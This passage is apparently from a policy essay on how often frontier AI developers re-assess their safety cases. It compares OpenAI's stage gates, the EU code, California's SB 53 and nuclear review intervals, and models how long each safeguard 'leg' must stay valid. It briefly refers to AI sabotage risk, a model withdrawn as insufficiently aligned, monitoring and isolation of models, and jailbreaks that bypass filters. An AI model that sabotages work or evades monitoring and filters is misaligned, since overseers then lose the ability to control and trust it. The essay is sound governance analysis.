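OpenAI relies more on checks that must be passed before work can proceed than on scheduled re-assessments. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI tests the model and its safeguards at each stage, and a model can't advance without a safety review. In September, OpenAI had also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning (training by reward) run.

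The argument relies on different legs at different stages. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's disposition, it depends more on isolation and monitoring. Evidence about disposition matters more as more people get access to the model. A review between stages is well timed because it comes just before the argument starts to rely on a different leg. It helps less when a model stays at the last stage while attackers improve.

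OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, partly addresses that weakness. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A good list of these conditions would set re-assessment triggers before anyone had a reason to avoid them. OpenAI also treats a single capability test result as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, so it already assumes that a capability-limit leg weakens after the test.

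Another OpenAI document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers the most serious risks. Its second version dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it.

### The European code and the American state laws

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it completes a full risk assessment before putting one of the most powerful models on the market. For its most capable models, the company then sends the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, its propensities and what it can reach and act on haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it is at least about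 as safe as a suitable reference model.

The code's triggers cover more than Anthropic's. A company must update its report early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case. Examples include further training, new tools, more computation per task, a serious incident or near miss, and advances that make the old evaluations look unreliable. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. Each of the three legs could lapse in a way that matches one of these examples.

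California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Williams and Freund think, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly match what California and the EU expect.

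SB 53 sets how often a developer must submit the summary but not how often it must repeat the tests behind it, so a quarterly summary could rely on old evidence. The annual review is also more general than re-certification. The company reviews whether its method for judging safety is still adequate, and it could keep that method even if its argument about a particular model had expired. New York's RAISE Act requires a similar yearly review and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

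| Rule | What starts the clock | What the developer renews | Separate treatment of a leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The last report, a much more capable public model, or a finding that an internal model is riskier | The whole argument, or one model's risks after a trigger | Continual attacks on misuse safeguards, with no fixed date |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | A model's move to the next stage | Tests of the model and its safeguards | Continuous attacks on the isolation of training systems |
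| EU code | The last report, a change to the model, an incident, or doubt about the evaluations | The full risk assessment and report | None |
| California's SB 53 | The calendar, a new or modified model, or an incident | The framework, a report on the model, or a summary of internal risks | None |

### Why a nuclear plant can wait ten years

A six-month interval looks strict compared with those for safety cases in other industries. Operators of British nuclear plants review each safety case about every ten years, the interval the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends. Operators of oil and gas installations in British waters must thoroughly review theirs at least every five years.

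Long intervals between reviews are tolerable because operators don't depend on the reviews to find most lapses. They inspect and test safety equipment on much shorter schedules, often of months. A nuclear operator also has to classify each modification by its effect on safety and, for the most serious, may need the regulator's agreement first. An offshore operator needs the regulator to accept a revised safety case before it makes a material change. The ten-year review covers problems that develop more slowly, such as how the whole plant is ageing, how far it has fallen behind modern standards, and whether many small changes have added up to a large one.

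A reactor also changes less over time than a company's set of AI models. It is normally still the same reactor at the end of a ten-year period, and engineers have decades of records on how steel corrodes and valves stick. Anthropic's August report described the company's models as of 15 July. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models by October.

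AI developers have adopted periodic review, and some have added continual testing. They have no close equivalent to the outside control of changes, though a company that follows the EU code must reassess a modified model before selling it. A five- or ten-year interval for AI would be indefensible on present evidence, and the nuclear example doesn't show that six months is short enough.

### Working backwards from six months

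Suppose that a developer reviews its argument every *t* months and will accept a fall in confidence from 100% to 90% just before each review. The three legs lapse independently and have the same mean lifetime, *m*. If the argument needs every leg, then

e^(−3*t*/*m*) = 0.9

With *t* = 6, *m* comes to 171 months, or about 14 years. If any one leg is enough, then

(1 − e^(−*t*/*m*))³ = 0.1

and *m* is only 9.6 months. The simplified version of Anthropic's February sabotage argument falls between the two, because it needs the capability limit and either of the other legs. It would require a mean lifetime of 5.2 years from each.

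| Time between reviews | All three legs needed | One particular leg and either of the others | Any one leg enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.1 years | 2.6 years | 4.8 months |
| 6 months | 14 years | 5.2 years | 9.6 months |
| 7 months | 17 years | 6.0 years | 11 months |
| 12 months | 28 years | 10 years | 19 months |
| 10 years | 285 years | 103 years | 16 years |

The seven-month row takes Anthropic's coverage date into account. The last row shows that no nuclear operator can be relying on the ten-year review alone, since nobody would claim that a piece of safety evidence lasts 285 years without attention.

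Anthropic's argument about known biological weapons depends on the filters, the vetting of exempt users and the protection of the weights all working. If those three parts were equally durable and Anthropic checked them only every six months, each would need to last about 14 years on average. That is about twice the time since OpenAI introduced GPT-2, and it is hard to imagine what could justify such a figure for any kind of AI evidence. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025.

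Ten months is much easier to believe. It is also the lifetime of the shortest-lived leg in the running example, and a redundant argument built on that example's three legs would still be above 98% after six months. Adding the earlier common cause, a shock that ends all three legs about once in four years, lowers that figure to 88.5%, so a six-month interval is slightly too long even for this redundant argument.

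Re-assessment every six months is therefore enough by itself only for an argument with real redundancy and few shared weaknesses. Developers haven't shown that their arguments meet these conditions, and Anthropic's sabotage argument seems not to. Arguments that are closer to conjunctive need to rely mainly on triggers and on testing between reports.

In the running example, we can calculate what share of lapses the developer would have to notice as they happened. If it stops the affected use as soon as it learns of a lapse, and repairs the leg before resuming, then only unnoticed lapses reduce confidence between reviews. To keep confidence in a conjunctive argument above 90% for six months, the risk of an unnoticed lapse must stay below ln(1/0.9)/6, or about 0.0176 a month. The legs have a combined monthly risk of 0.175, so the developer would have to notice nine in ten lapses as they happened.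 With reviews every three months, it would have to notice eight in ten.

Anthropic's two formal triggers couldn't achieve this alone, because neither responds to a broken safeguard, and the safeguard leg accounts for 57% of the total risk in the example. Even if the triggers caught every lapse in the other two legs, confidence would fall to 90% after 1.05 months, the same as for the safeguard leg alone. Jailbreak bounties, monitoring and automated attacks would have to expose more than four in five of the safeguard's lapses as they occurred. They might, but no published figure shows what share they catch.

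### The case for a fixed date

Outsiders can tell when a company has missed a date. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 was minor, but the company could identify it because its old policy set a numerical deadline. Outsiders could be less certain that an analysis was three days late if the deadline were counted from when Anthropic judged a model to be "significantly more capable".

Dates also help the people who review the reports. Anthropic's policy is to ask outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and few organisations can do such a review. METR reviewed one part of the August report and also investigated Anthropic's research, which took 11 weeks. It published both the review and the investigation on 5 November, about three months after the report. At that pace, if Anthropic issued full reports every month, two more would appear before reviewers finished with the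 first.

A fixed interval also leaves time for work that can't be hurried. Anthropic's experience with the three-month rule suggests that a shorter interval may produce more recent evidence of lower quality. Frequent but shallow tests would keep each leg's evidence recent but lower the leg's starting confidence, and a conjunctive argument has little starting confidence to spare.

### When models change faster than reports

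The main objection is that models now change faster than anyone can write full reports about them. Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026 and released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 between the two. Bengio and his co-authors had the same difficulty with the *International AI Safety Report*, which 30 countries support. They concluded that the field was moving too fast for a single annual edition and began publishing shorter updates between editions.

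A company could slow its model releases instead of speeding up its reports. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz then argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the release cycle had become too fast and that the company could skip a version. OpenAI acknowledges in its November account that its new requirements slow its releases. An advantage of gates is that a new model can't be released until it has been reviewed, whereas under a calendar it can run on old evidence until the next review date.

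A gate protects only against changes that somebody decides to make. To catch other changes, such as cheaper computation, a newly published jailbreak or a slow drift in how people use a model, the developer still needs a scheduled re-assessment or an alarm that doesn't depend on a release.

### Who decides that a trigger has occurred?

Anthropic's triggers are supposed to cover the months between reports, and they largely do for public releases. Anyone can see that a new model is on sale and look for an analysis of its risks. The company decides whether the model is "significantly" more capable, but outsiders can test the model and dispute its decision.

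For internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, so the rule limits the delay between determination and publication but not the delay before the determination. If a model starts to pose such risks in March and Anthropic makes its determination in June, the company can publish in July and still comply with its policy.

Something similar may have happened with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August report that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz,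 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, on her own reading of the evidence and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it.

Anthropic made its determination on or shortly before 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of that date in which the company declares the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. If METR's suspicion is right, the determination came almost four months after the threshold was met. With reports every six months, a lapse would be found after three months on average, so a trigger that slow would be no improvement on waiting for the next report.

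The delay could have happened in good faith. METR needed 11 weeks and unusual access to reach its view. It estimated that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice, and it rewrote the definition in February, April and July 2026, publishing the change each time. A company that both defines a trigger and decides whether it has occurred can still postpone it by accident, and outsiders have trouble telling whether the delay was deliberate.

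Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own account of how its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy attaches milder consequences, so the company has less reason to avoid an honest finding. But the argument in the running example relied on the developer stopping the affected use when a trigger fired, and a trigger that leads only to a published analysis doesn't provide that protection.

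Outside review could reduce the problem. Anthropic's policy makes it compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it, though that review may be private. Otherwise it is compulsory only if a report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its overall progress, but it judges that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not cross it, though it is uncertain about this. So it isn't obvious that any particular model has made a review compulsory, though METR did review part of the August report.

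*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has begun working with such evaluators. They could notice an overdue determination months before someone reading the published reports. They would help more if they could also start the 30-day clock themselves.

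Self-declared triggers therefore answer the objection for public releases, but only weakly for models in internal use. A developer could strengthen them by tying some to events that can be identified without judgement, such as the first internal use of any newly trained model, a score above a preset limit, or a single conversation that bypasses a required filter. These triggers would sometimes force reviews that turn out to be unnecessary, but they would also give outsiders a date to check, which is the main advantage of a calendar over a developer's own finding.
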